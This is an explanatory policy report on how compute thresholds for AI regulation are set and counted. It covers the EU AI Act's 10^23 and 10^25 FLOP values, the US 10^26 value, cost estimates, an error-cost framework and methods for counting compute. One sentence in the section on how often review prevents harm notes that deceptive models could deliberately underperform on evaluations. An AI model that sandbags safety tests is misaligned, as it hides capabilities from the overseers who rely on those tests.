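# Where to set compute thresholds for AI regulation, and why the evidence does not yet settle it

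## What compute thresholds are and which values are in use

A compute threshold is a rule that makes legal duties depend on how much computation a developer used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Above a stated number of operations, the developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities, protect it against theft or publish a safety plan. Most of these duties do not apply below that number. The European Union and several US states have such rules, and some proposed international treaties would forbid training above a set amount of compute. Most of the thresholds in law are 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26, which is ten times as many.

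### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model.

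A FLOP count measures the total operations in a computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a computer's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten weeks to reach 10^26. Policy writing often confuses the two units. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", though its comparison of frontier AI laws is otherwise useful here. Law can use either unit, which adds to the confusion. The 2023 US executive order had one reporting rule for the total operations in a training run and another for the capacity per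 second of a computing cluster.

Developers do not have to count operations one at a time. For most large language models a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another four.

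Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. It covers only training on the counted tokens, and what else belongs in the total is as much a legal question as a technical one.

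### Why regulators chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that better measures of danger lack. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because a large run needs chips and money reserved in advance. The EU relies on this, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to make the estimate before the large run begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed notification when a developer commits resources to that run. Compute is also a single number, which leaves less room for dispute than a list of capabilities. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) makes the related legal argument that a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers too unsure whether a rule covers them.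 Outsiders can in principle check the figure, because a company that rents out computing capacity can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold tends to spare small firms and universities. But they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates only loosely with a model's prediction error, which correlates loosely with capability, which in turn correlates loosely with risk. They would therefore use it only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

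### Capture thresholds and trigger values

Laws can use a compute value in two ways. A *capture threshold* determines whether a rule applies to a model or developer at all, while a *trigger value* determines when a particular duty, review or prohibition begins. EU law has an example of each.

The capture threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but its definition contains no number. Under its guidelines, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

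Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider then has additional duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

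Other evidence can override both thresholds. A system that only transcribes speech stays outside the general-purpose rules even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can fall under them. At 10^25, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU can therefore partly correct an error in its threshold case by case, but doing so requires an administrative procedure.

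The newer American state laws use 10^26 mainly to determine which developers they cover. A developer that has trained no model above that threshold has no duties under California's S.B. 53, even if one of its smaller models proves dangerous.

### The values in law

The table gives the main values in date order. The EU rows follow the guidelines and the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The executive order rows follow the clauses that Heim and Koessler quote. The US state rows come mainly from CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026.

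| Rule | Value (operations) | Date | Legal effect above the value | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, general models | 10^26 | October 2023 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 | October 2023 | The same reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
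| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Adopted June 2024; duties from August 2025 | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | In force; value unchanged |
| California S.B. 1047 | 10^26, with a training-cost test | 2024 | Safety protocol, incident reporting and the ability to shut a model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 | July 2025 | Indication that a model is general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | In use; not binding |
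| California S.B. 53 | 10^26, with a revenue test | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, with a revenue test | Signed December 2025 | Published safety framework and incident reporting | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 (to be confirmed) | January 2026 | Safety duties for the largest systems | In force |
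| Illinois S.B. 315 | To be confirmed | Approved by June 2026 | Safety framework and mandatory third-party evaluation | Approved |

The Illinois and Korean values still need checking against the legal texts. California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, not January 2027 as CSIS states. The later date is when New York's act takes effect, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

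The 10^23 threshold appears in both the executive order and the EU guidelines, but for unrelated purposes. The order used it to single out specialised biological models as a possible danger. In the guidelines, it marks the point where a model is probably versatile enough to count as general-purpose, which brings only the lightest duties. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader term because training could move to other kinds of arithmetic.

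### Where the numbers came from

The EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP has the best-documented origin. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission converted this into a compute threshold by estimating the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and seven of the eight are 10^23 or higher.

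The threshold is derived by arithmetic that anyone can repeat, but it depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, puts the earlier figure at 10^22. The Commission explains in a footnote that several models in its first sample had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had built them for research, and it judged them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Dropping them raised the threshold tenfold. Even in the final sample, size and compute are only loosely related. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and needed 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also did not test the legislators' premise that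 generality begins at a billion parameters, which was its starting point.

The Commission's public explanations of the 10^25 threshold give its purpose but no calculation behind it. The value was in the negotiators' text by early December 2023. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a Euractiv report of a compromise document that automatically classed models above 10^25 as systemic. Commission officials then briefed the press on the deal. According to techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, they suggested that the number was meant to capture the frontier models of the day, but said that lawmakers had not discussed whether it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*,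 which confirms that TechCrunch attended the briefing, called it completely unclear whom the stricter rules were for. If the account is right, the negotiators set a threshold meant for the leading models without settling whether the best-known of them were above it.

The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were then developing. *Recital 111* describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A later part of the recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. None of these documents reports a test of 10^25 against that demanding standard.

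The EU's threshold of 10^25 fits the models of 2023 fairly well. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection, had officially passed it, and that outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful of others above it too. They placed the frontier of that time between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's value sat at the lower edge of the leading group. That is consistent with the drafters having chosen the nearest round number below the largest existing models, but this explanation is only inferred from the value itself.

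The American threshold of 10^26 came slightly earlier, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls it the first "living example" of a compute threshold. Because no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 as of July 2024, Heim and Koessler read the value as a line for future models, whose capabilities would be the hardest to predict. They add that a regulator who sets 10^26 should believe that no existing model has worrying capabilities, even with the improvements developers add after the main training run. The clause that sets the value gives no reason for it, so it doesn't show whether the order's drafters had reached that conclusion or chose the number on other grounds.

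The order's lower threshold for biology can be partly justified. Specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. But Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all. There was little research on whether more compute reliably makes these tools more capable, data quality seemed to matter more than for general models, and many more organisations could afford to exceed a low threshold. By mid-2024 one biological model had an estimated training compute above 10^23.

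### What the tenfold difference meant in money

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching the two main threshold values at about $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, each capable of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low (8-bit) precision, with 40% of that capacity doing useful work. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so reaching 10^26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69.4 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs.

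Other estimates from the period differ, mostly because of what they include. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million and $7 million for the two thresholds. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and left out staff and all computing beyond the main training run. The Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of a model at 10^25 in the "tens of millions of Euros". The ratio between the two thresholds' costs is more robust than the absolute figures, since cost rises in proportion to compute.

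Clark was interested in who would have to comply. He wrote that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that Mistral, a much smaller French developer, was one of them. He expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. California's S.B. 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost of at least $100 million. By Clark's figures, these conditions were nearly equivalent in 2024, and the cost test would exclude more models only as computing became cheaper. Clark made his calculation after both values had been set, so it describes the burden each one imposed but cannot explain why anyone chose it.

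The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order that introduced it. CSIS finds that it remains the reference point for most US state bills. EU negotiators, who were drafting their own rules in the same weeks as the order, also used it as a benchmark, but CSIS does not explain why they chose a value ten times lower. In 2023, 10^26 exceeded the compute of every known model. California and New York enacted it two years later, when its position relative to the frontier had changed, as California's experience in 2026 would show. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, with tens of models likely to pass the threshold within months, and that it had not committed to a change.

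## Stating the purpose and the cost of each kind of error

Whether the Commission should raise 10^25, or an American state should lower 10^26, depends on the purpose of the threshold and on how bad each kind of error would be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a threshold "a simple decision rule". In statistical terms, a compute threshold is a classifier that sorts models by a single measurement. It can err by missing a dangerous model below the threshold (a false negative) or by including a harmless model above it (a false positive). In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) raised both concerns about a planned US reporting duty, arguing that it might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

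Which models a threshold misclassifies depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By that definition, a harmless frontier model belongs above the threshold. If the purpose is to prevent serious harm, the same model is a false positive. The main purposes of compute thresholds, according to Heim and Koessler, are to help regulators anticipate large-scale risks and to ensure that developers spend enough on understanding them. Reviewing a harmless model still serves the first purpose to some extent, since the regulator learns what a model of that size can do. But it is hard to say how much burden that knowledge would justify. If the purpose is to prevent harm, a regulator can at least in principle compare the harm averted with the money spent.

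### The error-cost rule

For a threshold T whose purpose is to prevent harm, the expected cost of its mistakes is:

(cost of a miss × expected number of dangerous models below T) + (cost of a needless review × expected number of harmless models above T)

The best T makes this sum as small as possible. Raising T reduces the number of harmless models reviewed but increases the number of dangerous models missed. An expected number weights each model by its probability of being dangerous, so ten models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous together count as half a dangerous model. The cost of a miss is the harm multiplied by the chance that a review would have prevented it, minus what the review would have cost.

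Put more simply, at the best T, the odds that a model exactly at the threshold is dangerous equal the cost of a needless review divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless review, the threshold should be set where about one model in 100 is dangerous. This works only if the share of models that are dangerous rises steadily with compute. Otherwise, no single cut-off will separate dangerous models from safe ones well.

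Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator is considering lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. This would bring 45 more models into review at $2 million each, and two of them are dangerous. The regulator and developers would together spend $90 million, so the change breaks even if catching each dangerous model averts $45 million of harm. The formula gives the same break-even point. The 43 needless reviews cost $86 million. Missing a dangerous model costs $45 million in harm minus the $2 million saved on its review, or $43 million, so missing both also costs $86 million.

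The $45 million is harm actually averted. If a review averts the harm only one time in ten, a dangerous model must threaten $450 million of harm for the lower threshold to pay. In general:

break-even harm = (models added × cost per review) ÷ (dangerous models added × chance that review averts the harm)

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. The ranges are also invented, but are wider for inputs that are harder to observe.

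| Input | Starting value | Range | Break-even harm per dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models added | 45 | 30 to 90 | $300 million to $900 million |
| Cost per review | $2 million | $0.5 million to $5 million | $113 million to $1.1 billion |
| Chance that review averts the harm | 10% | 50% to 1% | $90 million to $4.5 billion |
| Expected dangerous models added | 2 | 10 to 0.02 | $90 million to $45 billion |

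Doubling any one input either doubles or halves the result, so the most uncertain input matters most. Regulators can count models, and the median projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Developers can record what a review costs. The number of dangerous models between the two values is much harder to estimate, and it may be zero, in which case no amount of harm per model would justify lowering the threshold.

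The potential harm varies even more widely. A cyberattack on one company might cost tens of millions of dollars, while an engineered pandemic could cost trillions. In the last row's extreme case, there is a one-in-fifty chance that the added group contains a single dangerous model. At those odds, the lower threshold would clearly not be worth its cost if the danger were an ordinary cyberattack, but it clearly would be if the danger were a pandemic. A more exact figure for the cost of review would not change either conclusion.

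### The evidence a calibrated value needs

Calibrating a threshold means choosing its value so that the models above and below it differ in risk as intended, with a known error rate. The error-cost rule requires evidence on how common dangerous models are at each level of compute, how much harm they would do, how often review would prevent that harm, and what review costs.

There appears to be no published estimate of how common dangerous models are at each level of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the idea that legal thresholds meaningfully separate high-risk from lower-risk systems as an unverified assumption. Part of the difficulty is in testing individual models, because nobody can estimate the share of models that are dangerous without being able to tell which ones are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a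 security company's research lab, calls the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms "contested and largely unmeasured". Those are rates of harmful output from a model under test, whereas setting a threshold requires the share of models that are dangerous.

Kaur calculates how much testing this would take. A tester may want to know whether a model produces harmful output at some rate or at half that rate. If the tester sees none, the number of independent trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate is roughly 4.6 divided by the higher rate. If the higher rate is one in 100, that is about 460 prompts, which an existing public benchmark of 520 prompts can supply. At one in 100,000, it is about 460,000. Testers who adapt their attacks can need far fewer attempts. In an illustrative case, a method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and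 10% of acceptable ones yields as much evidence in a single attempt as 4,400 benchmark prompts do at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The obstacle is therefore partly the quality of the tests, which researchers can improve.

Even with perfect tests, the small number of large models would be a second problem. If testers examined all 45 models in the invented example and found none dangerous, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous models among similar models would still be about 6%, or nearly three in 45. That result could not rule out the example's assumption that two in 45 are dangerous.

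*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers mostly decide what is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, whereas established risk management usually relies on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Many organisations also assess "marginal risk", the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why the choice of baseline matters. A developer might compare its model with a world without AI, with the models already on sale, or with those its competitors are about to release. If every developer makes the last comparison, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows.

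*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes modeling all possible risk scenarios as extremely difficult and recommends starting with a limited, defined set. That would give a threshold-setter only partial figures, which would probably be too low because they would omit every scenario outside the set. None of these works estimates the harm from a dangerous model at a given level of compute.

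**How often review prevents the harm.** A review prevents harm only if it finds the danger, someone acts on the finding, and the action works. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 40%, the combined chance is 10%, as in the example. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for all three steps together, but there is some evidence about detection. Heim and Koessler point out that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability, so evaluations may have many false negatives, and that companies or deceptive models could deliberately underperform on them.

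*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers. It places the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This is a reason to doubt high estimates of what review prevents, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

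The most concrete estimate of what review costs is for a light duty, quarterly reporting. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to collect the reports that the 2023 executive order required. Companies developing a covered model or computing cluster, or planning to within six months, would have had to email a notification every quarter and then answer any follow-up questions, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the official estimate of the burden as 5,000 hours a year in total for 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At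 an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 per company. CCIA still called quarterly reporting too heavy and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

Estimates for heavier duties are much weaker. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes the economic impact of AI regulation as largely unexplored. It suggests that the burden could reach billions of dollars across the economy, but its evidence includes amendments to California's consumer privacy law, which apply far beyond frontier developers. AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* describes an attempt to have large language models estimate the hours needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. In earlier work with a similar method, the models often came close to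 official starting figures but projected higher ongoing costs, and the article concludes that official projections may be too optimistic. This suspicion is reasonable, but language models' estimates are poor evidence of what companies will spend.

On the other side, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserts that compliance would cost only a small fraction of development, but estimates neither cost. Whether this is true depends on the threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a $2 million review would add about 3% to the computing cost of a training run at 10^26 and nearly 30% at 10^25. The true shares would be lower, since development costs more than the final run's computing, but the tenfold difference would remain if the other costs grew in proportion to compute. Cost should also be the easiest of the four gaps to close, because the EU's and California's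 duties are already in force and regulators could ask companies what they have spent on compliance.

### Compute as a first filter

These gaps strengthen Heim and Koessler's case for using compute only as a first filter and generally leaving the choice of safeguards to later tests. They see a trade-off between how easy a metric is to measure and how closely it tracks risk. Duties triggered by a crude metric should be light and provisional, while a better metric can justify heavier, final ones. They would still let a compute threshold trigger some precautionary measures, such as protecting a model against theft, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

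Risk estimates would be the most direct metric, but Heim and Koessler reject them for the first step because they take too much work to produce for every model and depend on expert judgement where there is little historical data. Capability tests come too late for this step, since they require at least a partly trained model. Other fields have used similar arrangements. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, though user numbers alone are a poor measure of how much harm a platform does.

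A quick test before the full review would lower the break-even point in the invented example. If each of the 45 added models first had a $200,000 test, and one in five went on to the $2 million review, the total cost would fall from $90 million to $27 million. The break-even point would fall from $45 million to $13.5 million of harm averted per dangerous model caught. If the quick test missed one of the two dangerous models, the break-even point would be $27 million, still well below the original $45 million.

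The saving applies only to false positives, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches the quick test. A regulator that uses compute as a first filter therefore has reason to set the threshold lower than if every model above it went straight to full review. According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold above the frontier covers the few models with the least predictable capabilities but may miss dangerous ones, while a threshold below the frontier leaves the widest margin of safety but is the most likely to burden developers of harmless models.

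### Why a reporting duty can reach further than a licence

The cost of a false positive depends on what the developer has to do. A report takes staff time. A licence, or official permission to train or release a model, can also cause months of delay, during which the developer earns nothing from the model and users go without it. The next table applies the break-even formula to three duties, assuming that each dangerous model threatens $450 million of harm. The cost of a report is calculated from the official hours and the assumed wage above, treating each company as having one covered model. The other figures are invented.

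| Duty | Cost per covered model | Chance of averting the harm | Models covered per dangerous model at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $50,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Review | $2 million | 10% | 22.5 |
| Licence | $50 million | 50% | 4.5 |

On these figures, a reporting duty is worth imposing even if only one covered model in 90 is dangerous, although a report is far less likely than a licence to prevent the harm. A licence is worth imposing only if more than one covered model in five is dangerous. A prohibition would usually need a still higher share, because prohibiting a harmless model loses its whole value.

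*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that requiring developers to register large systems has little downside and makes the frontier much easier for a government to monitor, while rules against deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change. The case for reporting depends on officials reading the reports and acting on them. CCIA warned that the proposed US rule would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to review large amounts of information quickly. If a report averted the harm only one time in 1,000, the 90 in the table would fall to nine.

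Heim and Koessler argue that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The EU's two thresholds follow this principle, since the heavier duties begin at the higher one. The 2023 executive order departs from it when compared with the EU, because it asked for less but set its general threshold ten times as high as the EU's higher one. The two governments may have disagreed about how harmful a miss would be, or the EU may have counted on its exemption procedure to make false positives less burdensome. Neither published a comparison of the two kinds of error that would show which explanation is right.

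### Starting from acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company start by setting a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, rather than by adding up the losses from mistakes. For example, the threshold might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to the harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues do not go on to derive a compute threshold, and use compute only as a first filter. Deriving one in the same way would also require an estimate of how much training compute usually produces the capability.

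Other industries have set such limits. US aviation rules limit the risk of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically, though shipping is a notable exception. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such an analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

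Regulators have to decide what a risk limit covers as well as how high to set it. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and now have a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI regulators would face the same choice between a limit for each model and one for all models combined. If each of 45 models may carry a one-in-a-million annual risk of disaster, the total is about 45 in a million, and it grows with every new model. To keep the total under a fixed limit, regulators would have to allow each model less risk as the number of models grew.

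Under this approach, someone still has to weigh mistakes, but earlier, when choosing the limit. Koessler and colleagues treat the ratio of false negatives to false positives as one of three trade-offs in that choice, along with the balance of harms and benefits and the cost of safeguards. They favour a wider margin of safety where the harm is severe and irreversible. Some regulators go further and lower the permitted probability faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with ten deaths, but only a one in ten million chance of one with 100 deaths. The probability must therefore be 100 times lower for ten times the deaths, whereas the error-cost rule would require only a tenfold reduction if harm were measured in dollars without extra weighting. A regulator who shares the Dutch aversion to large accidents can give them extra weight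 in the rule's cost of a miss.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Both methods need estimates of rare and severe harm, which Koessler and colleagues consider the main objection to their own proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and weak points in society. Companies would also have a motive to estimate low, and precise-looking arithmetic could make their estimates seem more credible than they are. The invented example has the same weakness. Changing the expected number of dangerous models from 2 to 0.02 raises the break-even harm from $450 million to $45 billion, and current evidence could not show which figure is closer to the truth.

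Koessler and colleagues reply that risk estimates should inform a company's or regulator's decisions, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, without determining them. Exceeding a risk limit might lead to further tests or a notice to the regulator, and need not automatically stop a project. To make manipulation harder, they suggest involving outside assessors and dividing a risk into stages. Different people could estimate how much a model helps with conceiving, acquiring, scaling up, formulating and releasing a biological weapon, so that no single assessor controls the result. They also point out that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they release a model.

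That last point applies to thresholds too, and it is the strongest part of the reply. On the figures in the example, a regulator who keeps the threshold at 10^26 is acting as if reviewing the additional models would avert less than $45 million of harm for each dangerous one. Critics can challenge that belief without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The reply is less convincing as support for a particular threshold. As long as defensible inputs give break-even points anywhere from $90 million to $45 billion, the arithmetic cannot settle the choice between 10^25 and 10^26, and a government that claimed to have derived either value from it would overstate what it knows.

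## Counting the compute that went into a model

The error-cost rule treats each model's compute as known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it, and a regulator has to define what the estimate includes. Estimating compute mostly takes arithmetic and good records. Deciding what to include is harder, and for some models that choice alone determines whether they fall above or below a threshold.

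### Architecture and hardware

The formula introduced earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens, counts operations from the model's architecture. "Mixture-of-experts" models contain many subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token, so only the parameters in use belong in the formula. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct count is 6 × 10^24, below both main thresholds. Entering the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10^26, above both.

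The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked how much the omission matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, and the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, only about 6% less.

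A developer can also count from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

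Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 78 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, the size Meta used. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that many GPU-hours at full speed would total 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. At that rate, Llama's total would be 5.5 × 10^25, or 1.4 times the figure calculated from its architecture.

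Most of that gap comes from assuming 50% utilisation. Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models gives utilisation of 38% to 43%, which lowers the hardware estimate to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25. The chip-hours probably also include restarts and other time outside the main run, and the simple formula leaves out the compute used for attention. The two methods would agree at an average utilisation of about 35%.

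Llama's gap is typical. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Llama, assuming 50% utilisation, that would be about 4.6 × 10^25. Hardware records cover any training technique and reveal little about the model's design, but they cannot easily separate two jobs running on the same chip. A rule that excludes particular techniques therefore needs the architecture-based method.

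The European Commission lets providers choose their method and counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach a threshold in about half the time on the same chips. Erben and colleagues also support equal counting, except for models that replace most multiplications with one-bit operations, where they suggest cutting the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. They derive this figure from the energy the operations use rather than the number of operations, and a regulator should not mix the two measures.

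### What belongs in the total

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative compute includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first large training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission therefore asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

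Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test for the higher threshold. Compute would count if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their main reason is that a regulator cannot write a new rule for every training technique and that developers need to know in advance what to record.

Both approaches exclude failed experiments whose only contribution is what researchers learn from them. The count is therefore smaller than a developer's total compute use, possibly much smaller. It is less clear how to count a run that fails halfway. If the developer restarts from a saved copy, the work before that copy should presumably count because it helped produce the final parameters, while the discarded work after it should not. The Commission also excludes safety tests and other purely diagnostic work, as well as calculations that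 chips repeat to save memory. A hardware estimate based on raw chip activity would include those repeated calculations, so the developer has to subtract them.

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, causes more disagreement. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate it counts if the data is not publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 such samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data.

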